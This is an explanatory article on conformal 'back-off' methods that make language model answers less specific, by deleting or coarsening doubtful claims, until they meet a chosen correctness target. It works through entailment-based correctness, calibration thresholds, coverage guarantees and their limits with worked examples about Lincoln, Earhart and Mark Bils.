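# Making language model answers less specific to meet a correctness target, and what this costs in content

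## What it means to back off, and the statistics it relies on

Language models often give answers that are mostly true but contain a false detail or two. A back-off procedure makes such an answer less specific by deleting the doubtful parts, or rewording them more vaguely, until the answer has a chosen probability of being correct. The vaguer answer is more likely to be true but gives the reader less information.

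Suppose someone asks a chatbot who Amelia Earhart was, and it answers, "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 14, 1897." She was actually born on July 24. Suppose also that the chatbot has some sign that the date may be wrong but can't look it up. It can respond in four ways.

| Response | What the reader gets |
| --- | --- |
| Abstention | "I don't know." |
| Hedging | "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator, probably born on July 14, 1897." |
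| Deletion | "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator." |
| Coarsening | "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born in July 1897." |

Abstention is the safest of these, but it discards the most information. It removes the nationality and the profession along with the date, even though neither was in doubt. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) describes a hypothetical medical case where this loss could do harm. An image classifier processes a brain scan and assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three kinds of malignant tumor. If it is allowed to answer only above some higher confidence, it returns nothing, even though the three probabilities add up to a 99% chance of malignancy.

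Hedging keeps all the content and attaches a warning, but readers do not agree on what the warning means. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, review decades of studies in which people turned probability words into numbers, and different people gave substantially different numbers for the same word. They disagreed most about "possible", which some respondents put near zero and others near 50%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how people and models express doubt, gives a range of 17% to 89% for the word. People also take the same phrase to mean a higher chance when the event is common or its consequences are severe. Petridis and colleagues also tested 19 language models, which put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with about 37% for people. Most other words show less disagreement in these studies, so the evidence counts against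 some hedges more than others.

Stating confidence as a number only partly solves the problem. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, point out that "I think there is an 80% chance" could describe how sure the model is, which may differ from how often such answers turn out right. They also object that hedged statements are awkward to use or grade afterwards, because it is unclear how to handle them differently from other statements. For example, a database field for a birth date has no place for "probably". This is perhaps the stronger objection, since it applies to every hedge: however the answer is hedged, it still gives the wrong date, July 14.

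Deletion and coarsening change the statement itself, so it commits to less than the original did and the reader has no qualifier to interpret. "Born in July 1897", for example, is true as it stands. People often do this too. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) observes that someone asked for a birth date will give the full date for their own son, perhaps only the year or decade for a celebrity, and "I don't know" for a stranger.

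Coarsening can keep more of an answer than deletion. Deleting Earhart's birth date also removes the month and year, which were right. When the whole answer is a single claim, deleting it amounts to abstaining. For example, when Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT in December 2023 when Mark Bils was born, the sampled answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. The year is correct but all three days are wrong, so coarsening could still give the answer "1958". Deletion is simpler, though, because coarsening requires a way to decide how vague to be and to write the vaguer version, which can go wrong in its own way.

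Sometimes deleting a word or two is enough to make a false answer true. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes the launch of Google's Bard chatbot in February 2023, when a demonstration answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The first such pictures were nearly two decades older, but the sentence would have been true without the words "very first". Alphabet lost roughly $100 billion in market value afterwards.

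### Claims and claim scores

To back off from part of an answer, a procedure must first split the answer into claims, which are short standalone statements that each carry one piece of information. Some papers call them sub-claims or atoms. The Earhart sentence contains three, covering her nationality, profession and date of birth. In practice, a language model also does the splitting, following a prompt.

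Each claim then gets a claim score, which estimates how likely the claim is to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, tried two practical ways to compute it. In one, they asked the model how confident it was in the claim. In the other, they had the model answer the same question five more times and counted how many of the new answers contained the claim. The count is useful because an invented detail tends to change from one attempt to the next, as Bils's birthday did. The procedure then deletes or coarsens every claim whose score falls below a threshold.

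Taking these scores at face value would be risky. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Tanneru and colleagues, who found that the confidence models state in words is near the maximum almost regardless of whether the answer is right. So a threshold of 0.9 doesn't ensure that 90% of the claims kept are true. Someone has to set the threshold by comparing the scores with the truth on cases where the truth is known. Split conformal prediction is the statistical method for doing this.

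### Split conformal prediction

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) starts with the example of an image classifier, which takes a photograph and assigns a probability to each of, say, a thousand labels. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of labels that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α, where the user picks α. With α = 0.1, the target is 90%.

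Each set contains every label with a probability of at least 1 − q, where q is a number between 0 and 1. At q = 0.1, a label needs a probability of 0.9 or more. As q rises, the set never loses labels, and at q = 1 it holds all thousand. Statisticians call such sets nested because each one sits inside the next. The next step is to choose q.

This takes a calibration set: n photographs, perhaps 500, that played no part in training and that come with their true labels. Each one gets a score,

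s = 1 − (the probability that the classifier gave to the true label).

The score is the smallest q at which that photograph's set would have included the truth. If the classifier gave the true label 0.7, the score is 0.3. If it gave the true label only 0.05, the score is 0.95, and only a very generous set would have caught it. Now sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

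k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 500 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 450.9, so k = 451. If the 451st smallest score happens to be 0.85, then for every new photograph the method returns all labels with probability at least 0.15. A clear picture of a fox squirrel might yield a single label, and a murky one three or four.

A counting argument explains why this works. The new photograph's score can't be computed yet, because its true label is unknown, but it would have some position in a ranking with the 500 calibration scores. If the new photograph is statistically like the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 501 positions. (The rare case of tied scores needs a small fix.) The chance that it lands among the lowest 451 is 451/501, just over 90%, and whenever it does, the set contains the true label. The formula includes the "+ 1" because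 the new case takes a place in the ranking too. The same count shows that the probability of containing the true label exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.2 percentage points here.

"Statistically like the old ones" means that the old and new cases are exchangeable: reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. If the 500 calibration photographs came from one camera and the new one from another, exchangeability would generally fail. The new case would then no longer be equally likely to land in each position, and the 90% would no longer be guaranteed.

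The counting argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so the answer would be 451/501 whether the classifier were a large neural network or a table of random numbers. A bad classifier meets the target with larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the scores are random noise, the method returns random collections of labels, each large enough to meet the target. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that one can meet any target trivially by returning every label, which amounts to answering "I don't know". The method does this when the calibration set is too small. With 50 cases and a 99% target, the threshold would be the 51st smallest of 50 scores, which doesn't exist, so the method includes every label.

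The 90% is also an average over calibration sets and new cases, so it does not hold for each kind of photograph separately. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple score above tends to fall below the target on hard groups of images and exceed it on easy ones.

### From a set of answers to one vaguer answer

A computer can test each of a thousand labels against the cut-off, but it cannot test every possible answer to an open question, because the number of possible texts is unlimited. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) instead samples answers from the model one at a time, drops those that look poor or repeat earlier ones, and stops when a calibrated rule indicates that the collection very probably holds at least one acceptable answer. One application is writing radiology reports. In the paper's illustration, the first two sampled reports describe findings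 that the X-ray does not support, and the third is acceptable.

A doctor who receives several such reports learns that at least one is probably fine, but not which one. Quach and colleagues partly address this by also identifying phrases or sentences that are likely to be correct on their own. Mohri and Hashimoto consider sets of answers hard to interpret and act on, and return a single answer instead.

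The Bils case suggests another reason to prefer one vaguer answer to a set of candidate answers. The three sampled dates do not include his actual birthday, December 1, 1958, and further sampling might not add it. "1958" is still correct because it covers every day of that year, including days the model never produced. The vaguer answer is in effect also a set of answers, but it has a short name and a reader can use it directly.

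Researchers applied this idea to image classifiers well before they applied it to text. In *Hedging Your Bets*, Deng, Krause and colleagues arranged labels in a tree, where a kangaroo is also a mammal, an animal and an "entity". They built a classifier that aims for the most informative labels while guaranteeing a fixed accuracy. "Hedging" here means giving a less specific label, not adding words like "probably". In the 2024 version by Goren and colleagues, a classifier that cannot tell a Labrador from a golden retriever moves up the tree, adding up the probabilities of the labels below each node, and answers "dog" once the total reaches a threshold.

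Open-ended text has no predefined tree. Mohri and Hashimoto use entailment instead, so a vaguer answer represents the set of all statements that entail it.

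## Correctness defined as entailment, and the uncertainty set of an answer

One statement entails another when the second must be true if the first is. For example, "An Irishman won the Nobel prize for literature" entails "An Irishman won a Nobel prize" (O'Connor, 2025, *Factuality*). The second statement does not entail the first, because the prize might have been for physics.

Mohri and Hashimoto use this relation to define correctness. They compare an answer y with a reference y\*, which is a text or body of knowledge that they treat as true. The answer is correct when the reference entails it:

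y\* ⇒ y.

An answer can be less specific than the reference and still be correct, as long as the reference entails it. If the reference gives a birth date of December 1, 1958, then "1958" and "the 1950s" are both correct.

They then collect every statement that entails y into one set, the entailment set:

E(y) = {y′ : y′ ⇒ y}.

E(answer) contains the statements that entail the answer, which are easy to confuse with the statements the answer entails. For example, E("Lincoln was born in Kentucky") contains "Lincoln was born in Louisville, Kentucky", which is more specific but false. It does not contain "Lincoln was born in the United States", which is true but doesn't specify the state.

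By this definition, y\* belongs to E(y) exactly when y\* entails y. "The answer is correct" and "the entailment set contains the reference" therefore describe the same event, and they have the same probability. Statisticians call the probability that a conformal set contains the truth its coverage. For the image classifier, the set held labels. Here the set is E(y) and the truth is the reference, so the coverage statement

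P(y\* ∈ E(y)) ≥ 1 − α

is also a statement that the answer is correct with probability at least 1 − α.

### Where was Abe Lincoln born?

Mohri and Hashimoto illustrate the idea with this question and the reference "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". If a model names the wrong farm, Knob Creek, where Lincoln's family moved when he was two, a back-off procedure could drop the farm from the answer, then the town, then the state.

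| Answer y | What E(y) contains | Is the reference in E(y)? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Knob Creek Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky" | This answer and more detailed versions of it, such as "a cabin at Knob Creek Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky" | No |
| "Hodgenville, Kentucky" | All of the above, plus every other place in Hodgenville, including Sinking Spring Farm | Yes |
| "Kentucky" | All of the above, plus every other place in the state, such as Louisville | Yes |
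| No answer | Every statement, including "Idaho" | Yes |

Each set contains the one before it because entailment is transitive. If y′ entails y and y entails z, then y′ entails z, so everything in E(y) is also in E(z). Conversely, if E(y) lies inside E(z), then y entails z, because y entails itself and is therefore in both sets. "Vaguer" can thus be defined exactly, with z at least as vague as y when E(z) contains E(y).

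The best answer in the table is "Hodgenville, Kentucky". Backing off further to "Kentucky" drops the town unnecessarily, since the answer was already correct. For a new question, the first correct row is unknown, so the procedure uses calibration questions with known reference answers to choose how far to back off.

The last row needs a convention, because an empty answer isn't a statement. Mohri and Hashimoto write it as ∅ and stipulate that every statement entails it. This is the only property of entailment that their proof requires, and it ensures that every question has some amount of back-off at which the answer is correct. Abstention therefore always counts as correct, however easy the question.

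For a longer answer made of several claims, the reference has to entail every one of them. The answer's entailment set is then the intersection of the claims' sets:

E(answer) = E(c₁) ∩ E(c₂) ∩ … ∩ E(cₘ).

The sentence about Amelia Earhart gives the wrong birthday. A good reference belongs to the sets for "American" and "aviator" but not to the set for "born on July 14, 1897", so it falls outside the intersection of all three. Deleting the date removes that set, and the intersection of the other two contains the reference. Deleting a claim never shrinks the intersection, so it can't make a correct answer incorrect.

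Mohri and Hashimoto present the intersection rule as an assumption. After deletion, a language model has to merge the surviving claims back into prose, and the rule holds only if the model does this without adding or losing anything. They prompt the model to use only the supplied facts, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't guarantee that it holds.

### What the judge has to supply

E(y) is infinite, because one can always add another detail to a statement that already entails y. Its members don't need to be listed, because all that matters is whether the set contains the reference. A judge decides this by looking at the reference and the answer, and has to do so only for the calibration questions. For a new question there is usually no reference, and the guarantee depends on exchangeability instead.

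The guarantee holds for whatever notion of entailment the judge applies, and Mohri and Hashimoto mention domain experts, crowd workers and automated fact checkers as possible judges. "90% correct" therefore means that the chosen judge would accept the answer at least 90% of the time, which means less if the judge is lenient. Mohri and Hashimoto did the labeling themselves, using Google to check each claim, after they found extensive errors in earlier work with crowd workers.

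Ordinary benchmark grading works poorly for less specific answers. An exact-match test would mark "Kentucky" wrong because the string differs from the reference answer. Jiang and colleagues note that many automatic metrics also reject answers for being less specific than the reference, so they rewrote the grading prompt of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Their version checks whether the vaguer answer is relevant to the reference and consistent with it.

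Consistency is a weaker condition than entailment. "Lincoln was born in a house with two chimneys" is relevant to the question and consistent with Sinking Spring Farm, but the farm's name does not entail it. Most answers a model produces by generalizing from specific guesses probably satisfy both conditions, so the difference may be small in practice. Still, 90% correctness under one condition is not quite comparable with 90% under the other.

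The judge also needs some knowledge of the world. In Jiang and colleagues' main example, the question is "What is the largest US city?", the model's first answer is "Los Angeles", and the vaguer answer is "a coastal city". The right answer is New York by population and Sitka, Alaska, by area. Both are on the coast, so the vaguer answer is correct on either reading. But the words "New York" alone don't entail "coastal", so the judge has to treat common geographical knowledge as part of the reference.

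### Narrow and broad references

The definition does not specify what the reference should be. Mohri and Hashimoto allow a single reference answer, the Wikipedia pages related to the question, or even all facts accessible through Google.

The choice of reference can change whether an answer counts as correct. Suppose the model answers, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky on February 12, 1809." If the reference is only the name and location of the farm where he was born, the answer is incorrect, because the reference does not entail a date. If the reference is an encyclopedia article on Lincoln, the answer is correct. Adding true statements to a reference can make more answers correct but never fewer, because the longer reference still entails everything the shorter one did. A broader reference therefore makes the same answers look more accurate, and a procedure needs less back-off to reach its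 target.

An answer is harder to check against a broad reference, such as the whole web, than against one line of text, because the judge has to search for the relevant page and may miss it. Web pages also contradict one another. In strict logic a contradiction entails every statement, so an inconsistent reference would make every answer correct. In practice, the judge has to decide which pages to believe before asking what they entail.

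O'Connor stresses that factuality is relative to the grounding documents, so a correctness percentage is hard to interpret without a description of those documents.

### The same idea in possible worlds

Jiang and colleagues reach a similar picture using the idea of possible worlds from philosophy. A possible world is a complete way that things could be, and they treat a claim as the set of worlds in which it is true. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true in every world where "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" is true, and also in the worlds where he was born in Louisville. A vaguer claim is safer because it is true in more worlds. Jiang and colleagues treat abstention as the limiting case, where the speaker commits only to the set of all possible worlds and so rules nothing out.

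Their account of confidence builds on work by Jeremy Goodman. In this account, possible worlds form nested spheres, with the ones the speaker considers most normal or likely at the center and stranger ones further out. The speaker assigns each sphere a probability. To speak with confidence d, the speaker takes the smallest sphere whose probability exceeds d and makes a claim that fits it. Raising d enlarges the sphere, which makes the claim vaguer.

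Jiang and colleagues define what it takes for a claim to fit. A claim c describes a set of worlds V when c is true in every world inside V and false in every world outside it. In the notation of modal logic, with W for the set of all worlds,

(□_V c) ∧ (¬◇_{W∖V} c),

where the box means "true throughout" and the diamond means "true somewhere in". The second half rules out claims that are vaguer than necessary. If V holds only the worlds where Lincoln was born in Kentucky, then "born in the United States" is true throughout V, but it is also true in many worlds outside V and so does not describe it.

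They then prove a result that corresponds to the nesting of entailment sets. If b₁ describes V₁, b₂ describes V₂, and b₁ entails b₂, then V₁ is contained in V₂. In any world in V₁, b₁ is true, so b₂ is true as well. Since b₂ is false everywhere outside V₂, that world must lie inside V₂.

The two formulations are closely related. Let T(y) be the set of worlds in which y is true. Then y′ entails y exactly when T(y′) lies inside T(y), so E(y) is the set of statements y′ for which T(y′) lies inside T(y). An answer y is correct in Mohri and Hashimoto's sense when T(y\*) lies inside T(y).

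Correctness differs from truth. An answer y is true when the actual world is in T(y). If the reference y\* is true, the actual world is in T(y\*), so every correct answer is true. But a true answer can still be incorrect, because T(y\*) usually contains other worlds too, and the answer may be false in some of them. Correctness and truth would be the same only if the reference described the actual world completely. Adding information to a reference shrinks T(y\*) and brings correctness closer to truth.

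Nobody can list every possible world or every entailing statement, so Jiang and colleagues sample answers from the model and have a language model write a claim that covers some of them and excludes the rest. In their illustration, the sampled answers are Los Angeles, New York and Chicago. The claim "a coastal city" covers the first two and excludes Chicago, which is on a lake. If all possible worlds counted, the claim would be too broad to single out Los Angeles and New York, since it is also true in worlds where Miami is the largest city.

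A small manual check suggests that the model-written claims fit their intended sets of answers fairly well. For each of 53 claims, an annotator picked out the sampled answers that fit it. Measured against the intended sets, these picks had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.91, so about a fifth of the picked answers were outside the intended sets, and the annotator missed about a tenth of the answers in them. This is well short of the exact fit that the theorem assumes.

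### Hard cases

#### True claims that the reference does not cover

Suppose a model's biography of a little-known athlete correctly names the school she attended, but no available page mentions this. According to O'Connor, a text can entail a statement, contradict it, or be neutral. A yes/no judge must count neutral cases as either entailed or not entailed. Mohri and Hashimoto label such claims "unverifiable" and count them as not entailed, along with false ones.

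This definition measures whether a claim has support, so it is flawed if the goal is truth, because it counts true but unsupported claims as incorrect. If the reference is true and the judge is careful, the share of answers that are true is at least as high as the share counted as correct. But the unsupported true claims also make the calibration answers look worse than they are, so the procedure makes answers less specific than necessary and loses content.

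#### Subjective claims

One of the GPT-4 biographies that Mohri and Hashimoto print credits the Venezuelan athlete Roxana Diaz with "speed, agility, and determination". Race results don't strictly entail determination, so this claim should fail under the definition. But Mohri and Hashimoto label subjective claims separately and count them as entailed. This choice is defensible, because opinions are not factual errors and deleting them would make the answers look worse than they are. It does depart from the definition, though, and the resulting guarantee covers answers in which each claim is either supported or a matter of opinion.

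Jiang and colleagues handled the problem differently in their manual check, dropping two questions because the criteria were too vague. One depended on whether a name belonged to a "famous" chemist and the other on whether a surname was "traditional". Similar judgments remain elsewhere in their results. When asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, their system replaced "Kiev" with the less specific "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", which the grader accepted. What counts as a major center is partly a matter of opinion, so a stricter grader might have rejected the answer.

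#### True statements about something else

The condition y\* ⇒ y does not include the question. One of O'Connor's examples of flawed biographies of the actress Bridget Moynahan begins, "Bridget Christie is an English stand-up comedian, actress and writer." This sentence is about someone else, but it is true, so it counts as correct when measured against everything on the web.

The entailment definition of correctness doesn't require an answer to be relevant, but a judge can easily add that requirement. In the human evaluation for FActScore, a benchmark of generated biographies, annotators can mark a claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues' grading prompt for SimpleQA also requires relevance.

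#### Tautologies and near-tautologies

"Lincoln was born somewhere" is correct under any reference that concerns a real person. A tautology, such as "Lincoln was born in Kentucky or he wasn't", has the same entailment set as the empty answer, which contains every statement. These answers are true, so both the definition and the judge should count them as correct. Readers may still find them unsatisfying, because people expect a correct answer to be informative too, and correctness does not require that. A procedure needs a separate measure of retained content to tell a useful answer from an empty one.

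Language models do produce answers of this kind. When Jiang and colleagues prompted a model to make its claims less specific, it often replaced names with "someone" or "something". A model they trained for the task generally did better. At a moderate confidence level, it sensibly changed the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994 to say that he was born "in the year 1994". At a higher level, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". This second rewrite conveys almost nothing, and it isn't clearly more likely to be correct than the first. Being born in 1994 does not entail being born on an unusual day, so the entailment sets of the two rewrites are not nested.

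#### "A or B" answers

"Lincoln was born in Kentucky or Idaho" is correct because the reference entails that he was born in Kentucky, and therefore entails the whole statement. A judge would be wrong to reject it for mentioning Idaho. Its set of worlds is the union of those where he was born in Kentucky and those where he was born in Idaho.

Sometimes the only correct specific answer contains an "or". If the best historical source records that someone was born in one of two villages, the reference entails "A or B" but neither A nor B alone. E("A or B") is larger than E(A) and E(B) combined because it also contains statements like this one, which leave the choice open.

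Readers normally take "A or B" to mean that the speaker considers both options realistic. But under the entailment definition, a correct answer stays correct when anything is added to it with "or", so if "Kentucky" is correct, "Kentucky or the Moon" is too. Vaguer wording such as "a southern state" doesn't single out an unlikely alternative in this way.

#### Shorter sentences that claim more

Dropping a detail made every Lincoln answer vaguer, but in a negated sentence it makes the claim stronger. "Lincoln was not born in Louisville, Kentucky" is true, but dropping the city gives "Lincoln was not born in Kentucky", which is false. "This drug is never given to pregnant patients" might be true while "This drug is never given" is false. In both examples, the shorter sentence rules out more possibilities, so its entailment set is smaller. Words such as "all", "only" and "without" can have the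 same effect.

The definition and any competent judge handle these cases correctly, because the statement about pregnant patients does not entail the statement about everyone. A back-off procedure fails if it assumes that a shorter sentence must be vaguer. The risk is greater when the procedure removes words from inside a claim than when it deletes whole claims, although deleting whole claims can also cause problems when claims depend on one another.

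Such slips do not break the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto observe that it is hard to get a language model to produce a properly nested chain of answers, and they designed their method not to need one. It treats an amount of back-off as safe for a calibration question only if every larger amount is correct too. A rewrite that accidentally says more therefore makes the procedure back off further, which removes content from the answers.

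#### Missing caveats

Suppose a model answers, "Most adults can take this painkiller every day. People with kidney disease should avoid it." If a procedure deletes the second sentence, the first is still true. But a reader with kidney disease may well conclude that they can take the painkiller every day, since people generally expect medical advice to include important exceptions.

Something similar happens in one of the examples Mohri and Hashimoto give of their method working. GPT-4's answer to a request about John Estes listed several people with that name, including a blues musician and a football player, with a warning that it was unclear which one was meant. After back-off, the answer describes only the musician. The procedure removed false claims, and what it kept counts as correct, but someone who wanted the football player would get no sign that the answer might be about the wrong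 man.

The definition is at fault in both cases, at least if "correct" is supposed to mean "safe to rely on". The judge makes no error, and the reader's expectation is reasonable. Under the intersection rule, deleting a claim can never make a correct answer incorrect, so deleting a caveat never counts against an answer, however dangerous the omission. The scoring may also make such deletions more likely. When a claim's score is the number of re-sampled answers that contain it, a true caveat that the model mentions only occasionally gets a low score and is among the first claims deleted.

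## How the amount of back-off is set to meet a correctness target

Mohri and Hashimoto use split conformal prediction, with entailment sets in place of sets of image labels, to choose a single threshold that they apply to every new answer.

### The back-off function

A back-off function F_t takes the model's original answer to a question x and returns a version that commits to less. A higher threshold t means more back-off. With deletion, each claim has a score, and F_t(x) keeps the claims that score at least t. With coarsening, t could count the steps, so that F_0(x) is the original answer, F_1(x) is slightly vaguer, and so on.

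Mohri and Hashimoto require F_t to be sound, which means that it returns the empty answer ∅ at the highest threshold. Deletion meets this condition automatically, because a high enough threshold removes every claim. A coarsening procedure has to put the empty answer at the end of its chain, as Goren and colleagues do. Otherwise, a chain that ended at "Lincoln was born in the western United States" might contain no correct version.

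Soundness is a weak condition. A function that returned false statements at every threshold except the highest would still be sound, and the correctness guarantee would still hold. But calibration would set the threshold to its highest value, and every answer would be empty.

### The minimum safe threshold

For each calibration question, the procedure records how much back-off the answer needed. If y\* is the reference, this amount is

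r(x, y\*) = inf{t : y\* ∈ E(F_j(x)) for every j ≥ t}.

r is the lowest threshold at and above which the answer is correct. The definition uses "inf" because the safe thresholds may come arbitrarily close to r without including it. Soundness ensures that r exists, because the empty answer is always correct.

With deletion, r is easy to find because it is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or the bottom of the range if no claim is false. Suppose the claims in the Earhart sentence score 0.98 for "aviator", 0.96 for "American" and 0.63 for the wrong birth date. Any threshold above 0.63 removes the date and leaves a correct answer, so r = 0.63.

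This shortcut also saves work for the judge. An answer with ten claims has ten non-empty versions, the shortest with one claim, the next with two, and so on up to ten, so checking every version separately would take 55 claim checks. Mohri and Hashimoto prove that checking each of the ten claims once is enough, as long as merging the claims back into prose neither adds nor removes any.

Requiring every higher threshold to be safe matters when a model rewrites the answer, because a rewrite can introduce a new error. Here is a hypothetical chain for the economist Mark Bils, who was born on December 1, 1958.

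| t | F_t(x) | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | "Mark Bils was born on March 22, 1958." | No |
| 1 | "Mark Bils was born in 1958." | Yes |
| 2 | "Mark Bils was born in the mid-1950s." | No |
| 3 | "Mark Bils was born in the twentieth century." | Yes |
| 4 | No answer | Yes |

The answer first becomes correct at t = 1, but r = 3. If the procedure recorded 1 instead, it would wrongly treat t = 2 as safe for this question.

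Mistakes like this could break the guarantee. Suppose the target is 80%, 75% of questions behave like this one, and the other 25% are wrong at t = 1 and correct from t = 2 onwards. If the procedure recorded the first correct threshold for each question, it would choose t = 2, because t = 1 is enough for only 75% of them. But at t = 2, only 25% of answers are correct. If it recorded r instead, it would choose t = 3, where all answers are correct, though many are vaguer than necessary.

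Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that keeps the average of some loss, such as the share of errors, below a chosen level, provided that more caution never increases the loss. They prove that without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. To fix this, they replace the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, as r does for correctness. They warn that the fix is only useful when the loss already nearly meets the condition. If a model's rewrites often introduce errors, r will be high for many questions and the procedure will return very vague answers.

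Another option avoids the worst-case rule but gives a looser guarantee. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) picks the lowest threshold on a fixed grid at which the average error on the calibration set is within the target. He assumes that the cases are independent draws from one source and that the highest threshold is always safe, which is the soundness condition again. The true error rate can exceed α, but only by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. With 1,000 calibration questions and 11 thresholds, his bound allows an excess of about 6.7 percentage points, so a 90% correctness target would guarantee only about 83% correctness. Jiang and colleagues, whose rewrites may also fail to nest, use a different calibration method, Learn-Then-Test.

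Even deletion can introduce errors, because a model has to merge the remaining claims into prose. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a pipeline whose output would have been 100% factual if its splitting and merging steps had been perfect. The measured figures were 94.4% and 92.7% for text from two models. In a sample of 20 outputs with errors, merging was the cause in five. If the judge checks only the separate claims, r will not reflect merging errors, and the guarantee will cover the list of claims but not the finished prose.

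### Calibrating the threshold

The full procedure, which Mohri and Hashimoto call Algorithm 1, has four steps:

1. Collect n calibration questions with references, and have the model answer each one.
2. For each answer, have the judge decide which versions are correct, and record the minimum safe threshold r.
3. Sort the n values of r from lowest to highest, and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Call it q.
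4. For a new question x, generate an answer as usual and return F_q(x).

The first three steps happen once. After that, every new answer gets the same threshold, and nobody needs to look up its reference.

Suppose there are nine calibration questions, with these values of r:

0.12, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.78, 0.91.

The Earhart answer is the seventh. For a correctness target of 80%, α = 0.2 and k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so q is the eighth smallest value, 0.78. The new question is who Abraham Lincoln was, and the model's answer contains five claims.

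| Claim | Claim score | True? | At threshold 0.78 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lincoln was the 16th US president. | 0.99 | Yes | Kept |
| He was born in Kentucky. | 0.94 | Yes | Kept |
| He was born in 1809. | 0.86 | Yes | Kept |
| He married in 1842. | 0.74 | Yes | Deleted |
| He was born at Knob Creek Farm. | 0.70 | No | Deleted |

The procedure doesn't have access to the third column. It returns something like "Abraham Lincoln, the 16th US president, was born in Kentucky in 1809", which is correct. It also deletes the true claim about his marriage because it scored below the threshold. If the false claim about the farm had scored 0.85, it would have stayed in and made the answer incorrect. An 80% target allows up to 20% of answers to be incorrect.

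A higher target removes more content. At 90%, k = 9 and q rises to 0.91, which removes the birth year as well. At 95%, the formula gives k = 10, but there are only nine values to choose from. The procedure then has to use the highest threshold, which makes every answer empty.

### Why the target is met

Theorem 4.1 in Mohri and Hashimoto's paper states the guarantee. Suppose the calibration questions and the new question, along with their references, are exchangeable, F_t is sound, the values of r are all different, and α is at least 1/(n + 1). Then the returned answer is correct with probability at least 1 − α:

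P(y\* ∈ E(F_q(x))) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof uses the new question's minimum safe threshold, r_new, which nobody can compute without the reference. The counting argument used for the photographs shows that r_new is at or below q with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. If r_new is at or below q, then by the definition of r, q is a safe threshold for the new question, so the returned answer is correct.

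The last step would fail in the 75% example if r recorded only the first correct threshold, because r_new could then be below q while the answer at q was false.

There is also an upper bound. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so

k/(n + 1) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

To turn this into an upper bound on correctness, the proof needs the converse of its last step, which is that r_new is at or below q whenever the answer at q is correct. The converse holds when the entailment sets are nested, because an answer that is correct at one threshold then stays correct at every higher one. It can fail without nesting, as in the Bils chain, where the answer at t = 1 is correct even though r = 3. Such cases make the answers correct more often than the upper bound allows.

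The upper bound also assumes that every original answer contains an error, as Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, which extends the method to mathematical reasoning. If 95% of the original answers are already fully correct and the target is 90%, correctness will stay at 95% or more, because deleting claims can't make a correct answer wrong. According to Rubin-Toles and colleagues, the bound still holds approximately as long as the share of answers with errors is greater than α.

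Ties between values of r are a problem in practice. A claim score that counts matches among five re-sampled answers has only a few possible values, so many claims get the same score. Mohri and Hashimoto break these ties with the model's stated confidence and add a little random noise.

### How many calibration questions are needed

The position k must not exceed n, which means that n has to be at least 1/α − 1.

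| Correctness target | Smallest usable calibration set |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

These are bare minimums. With 19 questions and a 95% target, k = 19, so q is the largest of the 19 values. One false claim with a very high score would then set the threshold for every future answer, and most true claims might fall below it.

A small calibration set also makes the result depend heavily on luck. The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets, but a developer usually has just one. If the draws are independent, the correctness that a particular set achieves follows a Beta distribution, as Angelopoulos and Bates explain. At the minimum sizes in the table, this distribution implies about a 13% chance that the true error rate is more than twice the intended one. In the nine-question example with an 80% target, there is about a 20% chance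 that fewer than 70% of future answers will be correct.

Larger calibration sets reduce the spread in actual correctness. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which typically gives between 88% and 92% correctness for a 90% target. The variance is roughly α(1 − α)/(n + 2), according to the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, so halving the spread takes about four times as many cases.

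Mohri and Hashimoto labeled far fewer answers, 50 for each of their three datasets. They split each set of 50 in half at random 1,000 times, each time calibrating on one half and testing on the other. On average, correctness was very close to the target, as the theorem predicts, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers, and the small calibration half must account for much of the rest.

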